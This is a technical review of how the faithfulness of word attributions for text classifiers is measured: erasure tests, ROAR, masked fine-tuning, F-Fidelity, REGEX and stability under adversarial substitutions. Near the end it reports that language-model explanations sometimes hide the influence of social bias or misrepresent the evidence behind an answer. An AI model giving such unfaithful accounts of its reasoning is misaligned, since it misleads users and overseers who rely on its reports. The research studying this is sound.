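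Redundant words can make a good attribution look bad in this test. Suppose a classifier relies on "triumph" and the attribution correctly marks that word as important, but most reviews containing "triumph" also contain "beautiful". After the researchers hide "triumph" and retrain, the new classifier can learn to use "beautiful" instead, so its accuracy hardly falls. Recursive ROAR addresses this by computing new attributions for the retrained classifier, hiding more words and training again. After enough rounds, both words should be hidden.

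Retraining can also leak the correct label, because the choice of hidden words depends on that label. Suppose the only words hidden are those that an attribution identifies as supporting the correct label. A favourable review would lose "beautiful" but keep "slow", and an unfavourable one would lose "slow" but keep "beautiful". The new classifier could then learn that a visible "slow" next to a mask indicates praise. It would be accurate even though the attribution had correctly identified the important words.

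ROAR also takes a lot of computation, since testing nine attribution methods at nine masking levels would mean training 81 new classifiers. But the most serious objection is that it never tests the original classifier. It measures how useful the remaining words are to a new model, which may rely on words that the original did not use.

### Masked fine-tuning

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid retraining by preparing the classifier for the test in advance. They fine-tune RoBERTa as follows:

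1. Leave half of the texts in each batch intact, so that the classifier still learns the ordinary task.
2. For each of the other texts, draw a masking rate between 0% and 100%, with every rate equally likely.
3. Replace each token with the mask token at that rate.
4. Train on the whole batch with the original labels.

After each pass through the data, they evaluate the classifier on an intact copy and a masked copy of the validation set and keep the version that does best on the two together.

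The original label may seem wrong for a text with most of its words hidden, but the classifier sees many texts that leave the same words visible. Suppose that a share *q* of the training texts behind a particular fragment are positive. If the classifier gives the fragment a probability *p* of being positive, its average loss is

−*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

This is lowest when *p* = *q*. Training therefore pushes the classifier's prediction towards the proportion of positive texts among those that could have produced the fragment, which matches the averaging rule for hidden words. Random masking matters because the mask positions then give no information about the label.

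### What should a fully masked text get?

When every word is hidden, the only information left is the length of the text. If length is unrelated to the class, *q* is the share of positive texts in the training data. With 90% of examples in one class, a fully masked text should get probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Predicting 0.5 for each class would raise the average loss on such texts from 0.325 to 0.693.

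Entropy regularisation, by contrast, rewards a classifier for giving every class equal probability on nonsense text, whatever the class frequencies. Both targets can be right because the inputs differ. A scrambled comment has no label, so there is no reason to favour any class, whereas the classifier's task on a masked comment is to estimate the label it had before someone hid the words.

High confidence on a fragment can therefore be justified when the data are skewed towards one class. Suppose that 90% of comments are harmless and the only visible word occurs four times as often in toxic comments as in harmless ones. The odds of "harmless" are 9 to 4, so the correct probability is 69%, even though the word is evidence of toxicity. The word would have to be more than nine times as common in toxic comments for "toxic" to be the correct answer. This makes it much less surprising that RoBERTa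 keeps the same answer when Wikipedia comments are masked.

Class frequencies can't always justify high confidence on damaged text. The labels in SNLI and MNLI are almost equally common, yet RoBERTa remained highly confident on Gupta and colleagues' damaged inputs from these datasets. Individual words may still help predict the label, as in the hypotheses that Kaushik and colleagues' network classified without seeing the premise. To judge whether the confidence is justified, we would need to know how often the visible words occur with each label.

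*MASKER* and masked fine-tuning set conflicting targets for partly masked reviews. *MASKER* trains the classifier towards an even split between the labels, whereas masked fine-tuning keeps each review's original label. If 85% of the reviews that produce a given fragment are favourable, *MASKER* trains towards a 50% probability of "favourable" for that fragment, and masked fine-tuning trains towards 85%. Training towards 50% could also inflate comprehensiveness, because hiding almost any large set of words would lower the classifier's confidence, however accurate the attribution was.

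A classifier could learn to give each class equal probability on scrambled text and to predict the class frequencies on masked text, because only masked text contains the mask token. Deletion leaves no such token, so a classifier fine-tuned on masked text may still respond erratically to a fragment such as "did", which input reduction produced by deleting words.

### Does masked fine-tuning work?

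Madsen and colleagues tested two sizes of RoBERTa on 16 classification datasets, with five training runs for each. On intact text, masked fine-tuning performed no worse on average than ordinary fine-tuning, and better on some datasets. Leaving half of each batch intact mattered, because training only on masked text reduced performance and often failed altogether. Masked fine-tuning sometimes needed about twice as many passes through the data.

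Masked fine-tuning also failed in some runs. The bAbI datasets contain short artificial stories with questions that require combining facts, such as who picked up an object and where they went next. On two of these datasets, training the larger RoBERTa was unstable, and in the worst case three of the five runs failed. Madsen and colleagues expect better training settings to solve the problem. They excluded the failed runs from the average over all datasets, so the claim that performance does not fall applies to runs that succeeded.

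With every token masked, a classifier should do at least as well as one that always picks the most common class. The ordinary classifiers did worse, so they often predicted a less common label for fully masked text. After masked fine-tuning, they performed about as well as the majority-class baseline. But this test measures only which label gets the highest probability. If 90% of examples were in one class, a classifier that gave the two classes probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 would score as well as one that gave 0.9 and 0.1, although the first would be overconfident.

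Attribution methods choose which words to mask, so the masked text could still be unfamiliar to a classifier fine-tuned on random masking. Madsen and colleagues checked for this with a statistical test called MaSF, which compares the classifier's internal activations on a text with those on reference texts that have the same kind of masking as the training texts. Texts masked according to an attribution almost always passed the test after masked fine-tuning, but often failed it after ordinary fine-tuning.

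The exceptions show the limits of the test. Masked text from BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about a passage, passed even without masked fine-tuning, perhaps because the training set was too small to make RoBERTa forget the mask token. On one bAbI dataset, fully masked text failed despite masked fine-tuning, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to the small number of nearly empty reference texts. Passing means only that the test found no difference, and the model can still assign the wrong probability to a text that looks familiar.

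### Which attributions scored best?

To score an attribution, Madsen and colleagues mask the top 10% of tokens, compute a new attribution for the masked text, mask another 10%, and so on until all tokens are masked. They do the same with randomly chosen tokens. At each step, they subtract the classifier's performance after attribution-guided masking from its performance after random masking. The score is the average of these differences, in percentage points. A positive score means that the attribution found important words more often than chance.

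The table gives scores for the smaller RoBERTa. A signed attribution ranks words that support the label first and words that oppose it last. An absolute attribution ranks words by the size of their influence, regardless of direction.

| Attribution method | SST-2 | MNLI | BoolQ | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search (signed) | 56.4 | 40.5 | 21.2 | 41.1 |
| Leave-one-out (signed) | 51.6 | 34.7 | 26.3 | 40.2 |
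| Integrated gradients (signed) | 31.8 | 18.5 | 9.6 | 40.3 |
| Gradient × input (signed) | −3.7 | 0.6 | −1.3 | 19.7 |
| Leave-one-out (absolute) | 16.6 | 11.8 | 5.3 | 28.5 |
| Integrated gradients (absolute) | 13.7 | 9.1 | 3.0 | 29.1 |
| Gradient (absolute) | 12.2 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 28.5 |
| Gradient × input (absolute) | 7.1 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 27.3 |

Signed and absolute methods should be compared separately. Signed methods hide only the words that support the correct label, which can push the classifier towards the opposite label and lower its performance further than hiding every word would. Absolute methods also hide words that support the opposite label, so they cannot lower performance in this way.

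Within each group, methods that hide words usually did better than those that use gradients. Leave-one-out beat integrated gradients by 20 points on SST-2 when both were signed, but by only 3 points when both were absolute. The two were practically tied on bAbI-2. Multiplying the gradient by the input gave the worst results, and its signed version did worse than hiding random words on two of the datasets.

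Leave-one-out and beam search have an advantage partly because they find important words by masking them, which is also how the test scores them. Beam search even looks directly for the masking order that damages the prediction most. Crothers and colleagues warn that such evaluations may simply use one explanation to validate another. The ranking is still useful if faithfulness means predicting what happens when words disappear, but it doesn't show that these methods would do best under another definition. Beam search also needs a lot of compute, which grows with the square of the text's length, and Madsen and colleagues did not run it on their longest texts.

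Madsen and colleagues also claim that masked fine-tuning makes attributions more faithful, as well as easier to test. There is a good theoretical reason to expect this for leave-one-out, since its scores now come from the kind of input the classifier was trained on. They don't run the same erasure test on an ordinary classifier, because masked text would be unfamiliar to it and the test would be invalid. Instead, they compare their results with earlier ones from recursive ROAR. On SST-2, the absolute version of integrated gradients scored 45.3 with masked fine-tuning and 32.9 with recursive ROAR, on a scale where 100 means that hiding the top-ranked words hurts performance as much as hiding all the words. But the classifiers and the tests both differed, so masked fine-tuning may not account for the whole gain.

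Developers also have to plan ahead, because they must fine-tune the classifier this way before deploying it. Language models that generate text from left to right usually have no mask token. Madsen and colleagues suggest adding one in further training, or telling the model in the prompt that some of the text has been redacted, but they tested neither in these experiments.

### Fine-tuning a copy

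*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani et al., 2024) applies a similar idea to existing classifiers. It fine-tunes a copy of the classifier on randomly masked inputs and runs the erasure test on that copy. One copy is enough for all attribution methods, and the random masks don't leak the label the way ROAR's masks can.

The test also never hides a larger share of a text than was masked when the copy was trained. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, an attribution marks 40 as important, and the test would normally hide half of those, or 20. If the training masks covered at most 10% of a text, the test hides only 10 of the 40. It picks those 10 at random, repeats this many times, and averages the results. One score measures the loss of accuracy from hiding important tokens, which should be large, and another measures the loss from hiding unimportant ones, which should be small.

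This limit avoids heavily masked text, but the attribution still explains the original classifier, while the score depends on how the copy responds. Fine-tuning an existing model should change it less than ROAR's retraining does, but Madsen and colleagues' approach avoids the mismatch entirely because they test the classifier that people use.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether F-Fidelity ranks explanations correctly by replacing increasing shares of a good attribution with random noise. A sound measure should give noisier versions lower scores. They calculated the correlation between noise level and score, where −1 is a perfect ranking and +1 a completely reversed one. For one attribution method on images, the correlation was −0.60 for F-Fidelity, 0.81 for ordinary fidelity and 0.99 for ROAR, so the last two tended to give noisier explanations higher scores.

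F-Fidelity brought almost no improvement for text. With a recurrent network on SST-2 and BoolQ, ordinary fidelity already ranked the noisy explanations almost perfectly. Zheng and colleagues conclude that text classifiers are often robust to missing words, and they recommend the simpler measure for those that are.

This can be reconciled with Crothers and colleagues' results. Zheng and colleagues compared explanations of a single model, which Crothers and colleagues also consider legitimate. It is also easier to tell an attribution from a copy with 20% or more random noise than to tell leave-one-out from integrated gradients, so an erasure test might do well at the easier task even if the classifier's responses to masked text were somewhat unreliable.

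Zheng and colleagues suggest measuring accuracy at several masking rates to decide whether a classifier needs the extra fine-tuning. This check could mislead when most examples have the same label. A classifier that labeled every masked Wikipedia comment harmless would stay about 91% accurate at any masking rate, even if it ignored every toxic word left visible.

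## Does robustness training make explanations more faithful?

Robustness training is meant to keep a classifier's predictions steady when the wording changes, but several papers report that it also improves explanations. That can mean explanations become more faithful, more plausible or more stable, where "stable" means that similar texts, or similar classifiers, get similar explanations.

A stable attribution is not always faithful. An attribution that always highlighted the first five words would be perfectly stable when synonyms replace other words, but it would be unfaithful to almost any classifier. A faithful attribution also has to change if the classifier relies on "triumph" in one review and on a comma in a slightly altered copy.

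Yoo and Qi, Crothers and colleagues, and *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) tested faithfulness by erasure. Chen and Ji tested stability, as did *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) and *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021). None of these studies asked a group of readers to judge how plausible the explanations were.

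*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that different measures of faithfulness give conflicting results. One measure is erasure. Another checks whether the scores add up to the difference between the classifier's output on the text and on a neutral baseline. If the probability rises from 50% on the baseline to 97% on the review, the scores must add up to 0.47. Integrated gradients passes this test by design, but an attribution that assigned the whole 0.47 to a comma would also pass, so passing doesn't show that the scores identify the words the classifier relied on.

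### Explanations after A2T training

Yoo and Qi explained their classifiers with LIME, which makes many altered copies of a text, records the classifier's output on each, and fits a linear model whose weights serve as word scores. For each of 1,000 test texts per dataset, they made 1,000 altered copies, then deleted up to ten of the highest-scoring words. The table gives the area over the perturbation curve, which is the average fall in confidence after these deletions, in percentage points.

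| Classifier and training | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 7.78 | 33.43 | 12.78 |
| BERT, A2T | 10.74 | 34.25 | 13.18 |
| BERT, masked-model variant | 9.12 | 32.17 | 11.14 |
| BERT, back-translation | 6.02 | 0.39 | 11.10 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 0.35 | 0.01 | −1.09 |
| RoBERTa, A2T | 0.43 | 0.45 | −1.01 |

A2T raised all six scores, and Yoo and Qi conclude that it can make models more interpretable. But only BERT's score on IMDB rose by more than a point. Yoo and Qi also didn't delete random words for comparison, so a classifier that had only become more sensitive to missing words would score higher even if its explanations were no more faithful.

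RoBERTa's scores are hard to believe. Deleting ten words removes about half of a typical Rotten Tomatoes sentence, yet RoBERTa's confidence hardly changed on average. In the same study, TextFooler changed 94.4% of RoBERTa's correct answers on this dataset by replacing words, so RoBERTa's predictions did depend on particular words. Either LIME ranked the words badly or something went wrong in the evaluation. BERT's score of 0.39 after back-translation suggests a problem with the evaluation, since BERT's accuracy was normal.

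Yoo and Qi suggest that RoBERTa may be less interpretable than BERT. Crothers and colleagues reject this inference and attribute the gap between the models to how each responds to masked text.

### How REGEX works

Li and colleagues designed a training method, REGEX, specifically to make attributions more faithful. It adds three penalties to the ordinary classification loss:

*L* = *L*(classification) + 0.01 *L*(gradient) + 0.5 *L*(smoothness) + 0.01 *L*(attention)

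The first robustness term, the gradient penalty, measures how fast the loss changes as the word embeddings change, and also includes the size of the model's weights. The second, the smoothness penalty, is virtual adversarial training, which penalises changes in the output when the embeddings shift slightly.

The attention penalty works as follows:

1. Compute integrated gradients for the correct label.
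2. Mask the 15% of tokens with the lowest scores.
3. Run the classifier on the intact text and on the masked copy. For each, record how much attention the special first token pays to every other token.
4. Penalise the divergence between the attention and the integrated gradients scores, for both versions of the text.

Li and colleagues say this makes the classifier assign similar label probabilities to the two versions. But the penalty compares only attention with attributions, so the classifier never learns directly which label a masked text should get. Training takes about 2.1 times as long as usual.

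REGEX made BERT more robust to one attack, which changes names and contractions. On 400 IMDB reviews, the attack's success rate fell from 11.7% to 3.2%, while accuracy on the original reviews fell from 96% to 93%.

### REGEX compared with random attributions

Li and colleagues measured sufficiency and comprehensiveness but rescaled both so that higher is better. If *r* stands for the top-ranked words and hiding words lowers the probability of the original prediction, their formulas simplify to

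sufficiency = 1 − [*p*(*x*) − *p*(*r* alone)] / [*p*(*x*) − *p*(blank)]

comprehensiveness = [*p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *r*)] / [*p*(*x*) − *p*(blank)]

They describe the reference input as one with no tokens erased, but that would make the denominator zero, so they must mean one with every token erased. They average the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

The rescaling makes every score depend on how the classifier responds to a blank text, an extremely unfamiliar input. Suppose hiding the top words lowers a probability from 0.95 to 0.65. If the classifier gives the blank text 0.50, comprehensiveness is 0.30/0.45, or 0.67. If it gives the blank text 0.20, comprehensiveness is 0.30/0.75, or 0.40, although the attribution and the fall in probability are the same.

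On SST, a dataset of film-review sentences, REGEX raised the sufficiency of integrated gradients from 0.41 to 0.49 and its comprehensiveness from 0.26 to 0.43. Li and colleagues also scored random attributions, which makes it possible to distinguish better explanations from a general change in the scores. The table shows results for integrated gradients before and after REGEX. The margin is the integrated gradients score minus the random score. The last three datasets contain Amazon reviews.

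| Dataset | Sufficiency, random | Sufficiency, attribution | Margin | Comprehensiveness, random | Comprehensiveness, attribution | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38 → 0.30 | 0.41 → 0.49 | 0.03 → 0.19 | 0.19 → 0.22 | 0.26 → 0.43 | 0.07 → 0.21 |
| IMDB | 0.32 → 0.34 | 0.36 → 0.53 | 0.04 → 0.19 | 0.16 → 0.17 | 0.24 → 0.32 | 0.08 → 0.15 |
| Yelp | 0.23 → 0.35 | 0.25 → 0.53 | 0.02 → 0.18 | 0.12 → 0.10 | 0.16 → 0.23 | 0.04 → 0.13 |
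| Digital music | 0.34 → 0.50 | 0.39 → 0.62 | 0.05 → 0.12 | 0.13 → 0.18 | 0.17 → 0.24 | 0.04 → 0.06 |
| Pantry | 0.25 → 0.55 | 0.27 → 0.52 | 0.02 → −0.03 | 0.20 → 0.15 | 0.25 → 0.17 | 0.05 → 0.02 |
| Instruments | 0.16 → 0.52 | 0.17 → 0.58 | 0.01 → 0.06 | 0.26 → 0.16 | 0.29 → 0.19 | 0.03 → 0.03 |

On SST, IMDB and Yelp, the margins over the random scores grew clearly. On the pantry reviews, sufficiency nearly doubled, but the random score rose even more, so integrated gradients ended up worse than chance. Comprehensiveness fell on two of the Amazon datasets, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that fidelity improved in all settings.

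Two other attribution methods improved more consistently. DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activation with a reference value, had larger margins on both measures for all six datasets. On SST, its sufficiency margin rose from 0.04 to 0.41. Scaled attention, which multiplies attention by its gradient, also improved in every case, but REGEX trains attention to match another attribution, so some of that improvement may result directly from the training objective.

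Li and colleagues also trained new classifiers on only the top-ranked words, so that fragments were not unfamiliar input. The words chosen by DeepLift became more useful on all six datasets, with the F1 score on SST rising from 84.4 to 87.3. With the words chosen by integrated gradients, the score rose by only a point on SST and fell slightly on IMDB and Yelp. Like ROAR, this check measures how useful the words are to a new classifier. The choice of words may also leak the first classifier's prediction. On Yelp, a tenth of the words gave a score of 97.1, compared with 96.1 for the full text.

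### Which part of REGEX helps?

REGEX trains partly on masked text and its evaluation erases words, so exposure to masks during training could explain some of the gain. Li and colleagues repeated the SST experiment with parts of the method removed, and their results can be used to check this. The table gives margins over random attributions.

| Training | Integrated gradients, sufficiency | Integrated gradients, comprehensiveness | DeepLift, sufficiency | DeepLift, comprehensiveness |
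|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Full REGEX | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Attention penalty, no robustness terms | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Robustness terms, no attention penalty | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Full REGEX without smoothness penalty | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Full REGEX without gradient penalty | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

REGEX uses masked text only in its attention penalty. Without that penalty, integrated gradients did slightly better and DeepLift kept most of its gain. With the attention penalty but no robustness terms, the margins were close to those of ordinary training. Familiarity with masks therefore can't explain most of the improvement on SST, which seems to come from the robustness terms.

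The margins also explain a result that puzzled Li and colleagues, in which removing either robustness term alone lowered sufficiency more than removing both. For integrated gradients, sufficiency was 0.33 without the smoothness penalty, 0.40 without the gradient penalty and 0.42 without either. They suggest that the terms interact or that the results are noisy. But the random scores also differed, at 0.27, 0.23 and 0.38. Subtracting these leaves margins of 0.06, 0.17 and 0.04, so removing both terms did the most harm.

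The importance of the smoothness penalty is surprising, however, because Li and colleagues report a perturbation size of only 0.00001. Such a small change to the embeddings should barely affect the output, so there should be almost nothing to penalise. The perturbations may have been larger in practice, or the results may vary a lot between training runs.

Using the robustness terms alone also lowered the score on intact SST text to 85.2, with a standard deviation of 2.8, compared with 90.1 for ordinary training and 89.7 for the full method.

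The random baseline also doesn't rule out the possibility that integrated gradients identified the right words in the ordinary classifier too, but that the classifier's erratic responses to heavily damaged text hid this. Robustness training could then have made the responses more regular without making the attributions more accurate. This is a real possibility because Li and colleagues erase between 50% and 99% of a text when they measure sufficiency.

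### Thirty-two adversarially trained classifiers

Crothers and colleagues tested whether adversarial training raises fidelity more generally. They trained 32 classifiers, one for each combination of two models (BERT and RoBERTa), four datasets and four attacks. Each training set was half original texts and half adversarial examples from one attack. They then masked words in the order given by integrated gradients until the predicted label changed. The table gives fidelity on intact test texts as a percentage, and the "after" columns show the range over the four attacks.

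| Dataset | BERT before | BERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 49.1 | 45.4 to 49.9 | 45.5 | 42.0 to 49.2 |
| Tweets about climate change | 67.8 | 65.8 to 69.4 | 72.2 | 68.8 to 72.4 |
| Wikipedia comments | 30.4 | 41.2 to 64.3 | 11.8 | 28.0 to 61.3 |
| Civil Comments | 10.3 | 32.1 to 80.5 | 5.0 | 60.3 to 86.9 |

Crothers and colleagues conclude that adversarial training has no consistent effect on fidelity, but fidelity rose for all 16 classifiers trained to detect toxic comments. For the other 16, it rose or fell by less than four points. Each combination of model and dataset had about 200 test texts, so the smaller changes could be due to chance.

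The large increases in fidelity are not necessarily improvements. Before adversarial training, BERT kept the same label on 88% of the Civil Comments no matter how many words were hidden, and each of these comments contributed zero to fidelity. No comment can contribute more than 100%, so a score of 80.5 after training means that the label changed on at least 80.5% of all the comments. Masking therefore altered the prediction more often after training, but this is little evidence of whether the attributions were right.

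After training on examples from HotFlip, one of the four attacks, RoBERTa had a fidelity of 86.9 on intact Civil Comments but only 1.0 on HotFlip's adversarial examples. This may be because it had learned to treat strange symbols as a sign of toxicity, which would make sense if most of the attacked comments in its training data were toxic. Masking a harmless comment would then change the label to "toxic", while masking a disguised toxic comment would leave the label unchanged. The fidelity scores could therefore differ this much even if the attributions were equally good in both cases.

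High fidelity can also result from a successful attack. Before adversarial training, BERT's fidelity on SST-2 was 49.1 for intact texts but between 69.0 and 87.9 for adversarial examples that had fooled it. An attack usually changes only a few words, and those words cause the wrong prediction. Integrated gradients ranks them highly, so masking them soon restores the original prediction.

These results strengthen Crothers and colleagues' case against using erasure scores to compare classifiers. Crothers and colleagues add that a classifier scores higher when it relies on very few words, which may make it less robust or less fair.

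Their argument against such comparisons applies directly to the A2T results, which compare raw scores from different classifiers. It weakens the REGEX results on SST, IMDB and Yelp less, because the margins over random attributions also grew. Crothers and colleagues report no random baseline, so we can't tell whether their classifiers' margins over random attributions changed. They also trained on altered words, whereas REGEX smooths the classifier's response to changes in the embeddings, and the two methods may affect explanations differently.

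### A fairer test

A fairer test would give both classifiers masked fine-tuning, one with robustness training and one without. Both would then know how to respond to missing words. Researchers would mask words in the order given by the attribution, repeat this in random order, and compare the margins:

benefit = (attribution − random) with robustness training − (attribution − random) without it

For comprehensiveness on SST, the REGEX figures would give (0.43 − 0.22) − (0.26 − 0.19), or 0.14, but those classifiers had no masked fine-tuning. The test would also need several training runs for each method to average out the effect of the starting weights.

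*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes a similar requirement in its definition of faithfulness. An attribution must predict the effects of a specified set of changes to the model's input or internal state, and the model must have been trained to handle those changes.

Even this comparison could penalise a robust classifier that relies on many words instead of one or two, because hiding any few of them would do little harm. To correct for this, a beam search can be used to find the most damaging masking order, and the attribution's margin over random masking can be measured as a share of that order's margin. Suppose random masking lowers accuracy by 10 points for both classifiers. For the ordinary one, masking in the attribution's order lowers it by 40 points and the most damaging order by 50, so the attribution captures 30 of 40 achievable points, or 75%. For the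 robust one, the falls are 25 and 28 points, so its attribution is more accurate, capturing 15 of 18 points, or 83%, although its margin over random masking is half as large.

### Stability between similar texts

FLAT trains a classifier to give a word and its substitute equal importance, so Chen and Ji also tested whether the classifier's explanations change less under attack. They ranked the words of each original text and its adversarial version by integrated gradients and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the results for TextFooler.

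| Dataset | BERT, ordinary | BERT, adversarial training | BERT, FLAT | CNN, ordinary | CNN, adversarial training | CNN, FLAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| IMDB | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| AG News | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| TREC | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

FLAT had the highest value in all 32 of Chen and Ji's comparisons, which covered four types of model, four datasets and two attacks. Ordinary adversarial training had no reliable effect. Compared with no adversarial training, it raised the value 14 times, lowered it 12 times and left it unchanged 6 times. Comparing the five highest-ranked words gave similar results, as did using explanations from LIME.

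A classifier can keep its answer while its explanation changes. In one example, TextFooler replaced "treat" with "cure" in the favourable review "jacquot's tosca is a treat". After ordinary adversarial training, a recurrent network classified both versions as positive, but the most important word in the explanation changed from "treat" to "is". Some change may be reasonable because "cure" is a poor synonym here, but relying on "is" makes little sense in either version.

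A weakness of the comparison with ordinary classifiers is that the attack changed most of the ordinary BERT's correct predictions on SST-2, and an explanation should change when the prediction does. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that existing stability measures largely ignore differences in the model's output, and so may reveal weaknesses of the network instead of the attribution method. Comparing only the texts on which all the classifiers kept their original predictions would separate the stability of explanations from the stability of predictions.

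Ivankay and colleagues' attack substitutes words to change a classifier's explanation while keeping its prediction the same. It masks each word in turn to measure how much the explanation changes, then works through the words, starting with those that change it most. For each, it tries up to 15 similar words with the same part of speech and keeps the one that changes the explanation most without changing the predicted label. Across five datasets and six types of model, this lowered the correlation between the original and new attributions much more than random substitutions did.

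In one example, the attack changed "excitement" to "arousal" and "power" to "wattage" in a film review, and the correlation between the explanations fell to 0.18. In another, it changed "rumsfeld" to "clinton" and "location" to "places" in a headline. The classifier's confidence in "World" news fell only from 0.99 to 0.97, but the correlation was −0.07. Swapping one politician for another changes the headline's meaning, although the topic stays the same.

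Substitutions that the attack chose for one model or attribution method also disrupted explanations from others, though less severely. Even a fixed list of common replacements, such as "cinematographic" for "movie", disrupted explanations more than random synonyms did.

Ivankay and colleagues assume, following Jacovi and Goldberg, that similar inputs with similar outputs should have similar explanations, so they infer that the explanations are unfaithful. But a classifier may reach the same label from different words after a substitution, in which case a faithful explanation has to change. Their results show a problem that robustness training might address, but they didn't test any classifiers trained that way.

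Certified methods can guarantee a limited form of stability. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) explains classifiers that vote over many random fragments of a text. In its main experiments, the classifier votes over 10,000 fragments, each containing 20% of the text's words. If an attacker changes a limited number of words, the method can guarantee that a certain share of the changed words will appear among those it reports as important. The guaranteed share rises when the explanation lists more words and falls when the attacker is allowed to change more.

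### Stability between similar classifiers

Zafar and colleagues tested stability in another way, by training pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of the layers added to a pretrained model. The two classifiers in a pair gave the same label to the vast majority of texts. *More Than Words* (2021) reports that such pairs agreed on almost 100% of IMDB reviews and Wikipedia comments.

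To compare explanations, Zafar and colleagues took the 25% of tokens ranked most important for each classifier and divided the number of tokens on both lists by the number on either list. Identical lists score 100%, and random lists would score about 14%. For BERT on SST-2, integrated gradients scored 53%, so about 69% of the tokens on each list were also on the other.

They also compared each trained classifier with a copy whose added layers had random weights. The table shows the overlap averaged over four datasets and four model types. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and KernelSHAP estimates a word's contribution by hiding different combinations of words.

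| Attribution method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

For the gradient methods, the explanations of a trained classifier resembled those of its untrained copy about as much as those of its trained twin. This is less alarming than it looks, since some similarity is natural when the untrained copy keeps the trained classifier's pretrained encoder, which contains most of the weights.

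Zafar and colleagues also treat it as a failure that attributions did better than random ones in an erasure test on the untrained copies. But a faithful method should pass that test, because an untrained classifier's output still depends more on some words than on others, and the method is meant to find those words whether or not they relate to sentiment. The result does show that a score above random is not evidence that the classifier has learned something sensible.

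When two trained classifiers get different explanations, both explanations may be correct. A favourable review often contains several words of praise, so one classifier may rely on "triumph" and the other on "beautiful". Zafar and colleagues name this redundancy as a possible cause of differing explanations. Two classifiers that agree on intact reviews may also disagree on damaged ones, or on the artificial embeddings that integrated gradients uses.

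Li and colleagues repeated this test for REGEX with scaled attention and four sets of starting weights. The average overlap rose from 36% to 49% for BERT and from 40% to 54% for the large version of RoBERTa. For BERT, the overlap with an untrained classifier stayed near 20%, so REGEX had not simply made all explanations alike. But they tested only the full method, which also trains attention to match integrated gradients, so the robustness terms may not be responsible for the increase.

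### More convincing highlights

The evidence on plausibility is mostly anecdotal. Li and colleagues show highlights for two IMDB reviews chosen at random. After REGEX training, the highlighted words in the positive review included "wonderful", "excellent" and "great". They find these highlights intuitive but say a study with human readers is still to be done. Feng and colleagues did ask crowd workers to judge reduced texts, but their aim was to evaluate entropy regularisation.

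*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) states that adversarial training often gives image classifiers features that people find easier to interpret. It adds that, for other kinds of data, the features that make a model robust may not match patterns that people recognise, and adversarial training can make explanations less faithful.

### Explanations from language models

Large language models can give written explanations of their answers, but these are often plausible without being faithful. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) tests this by having another language model change one concept in a question, such as a person's characteristics or a piece of medical evidence. It measures how the answers change, then compares the concepts that affect them with those the explanation implies do. In some cases, the explanations hid the influence of social bias or misrepresented which medical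 evidence had affected the answer.

Researchers have also begun to train language models to give faithful explanations. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on three classification tasks, including sentiment and natural language inference. The explanations used for training score higher on faithfulness than the ones the models originally wrote. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that researchers can't simply reuse such examples, because a faithful explanation depends on how a particular model makes its decisions, and training changes the model. It also reports that fine-tuned models struggle to state the factors they have correctly identified as influential. These studies train for faithfulness directly, so they don't show whether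 robustness training would have the same effect.

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares an adversarially trained language model with a standard one, but it examines the models' internal features instead of their input words. It extracts these features with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into many components, few of which are active at once. On a task of working out which person in a sentence receives something, 276 features accounted for 90% of the total attribution in the adversarially trained model, compared with 343 in the standard one. On a number-comparison task, the figures were 63 and 90 features.

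Using fewer features doesn't make a model's attributions more faithful, though it might make the model easier to inspect. A more direct check was to switch off features and measure the effect on the output. This gave less consistent results, and the difference between the models reversed in one of three repetitions of the first task. The adversarially trained model was also worse at comparing numbers, so it may have used fewer features on that task because it had learned less about it.
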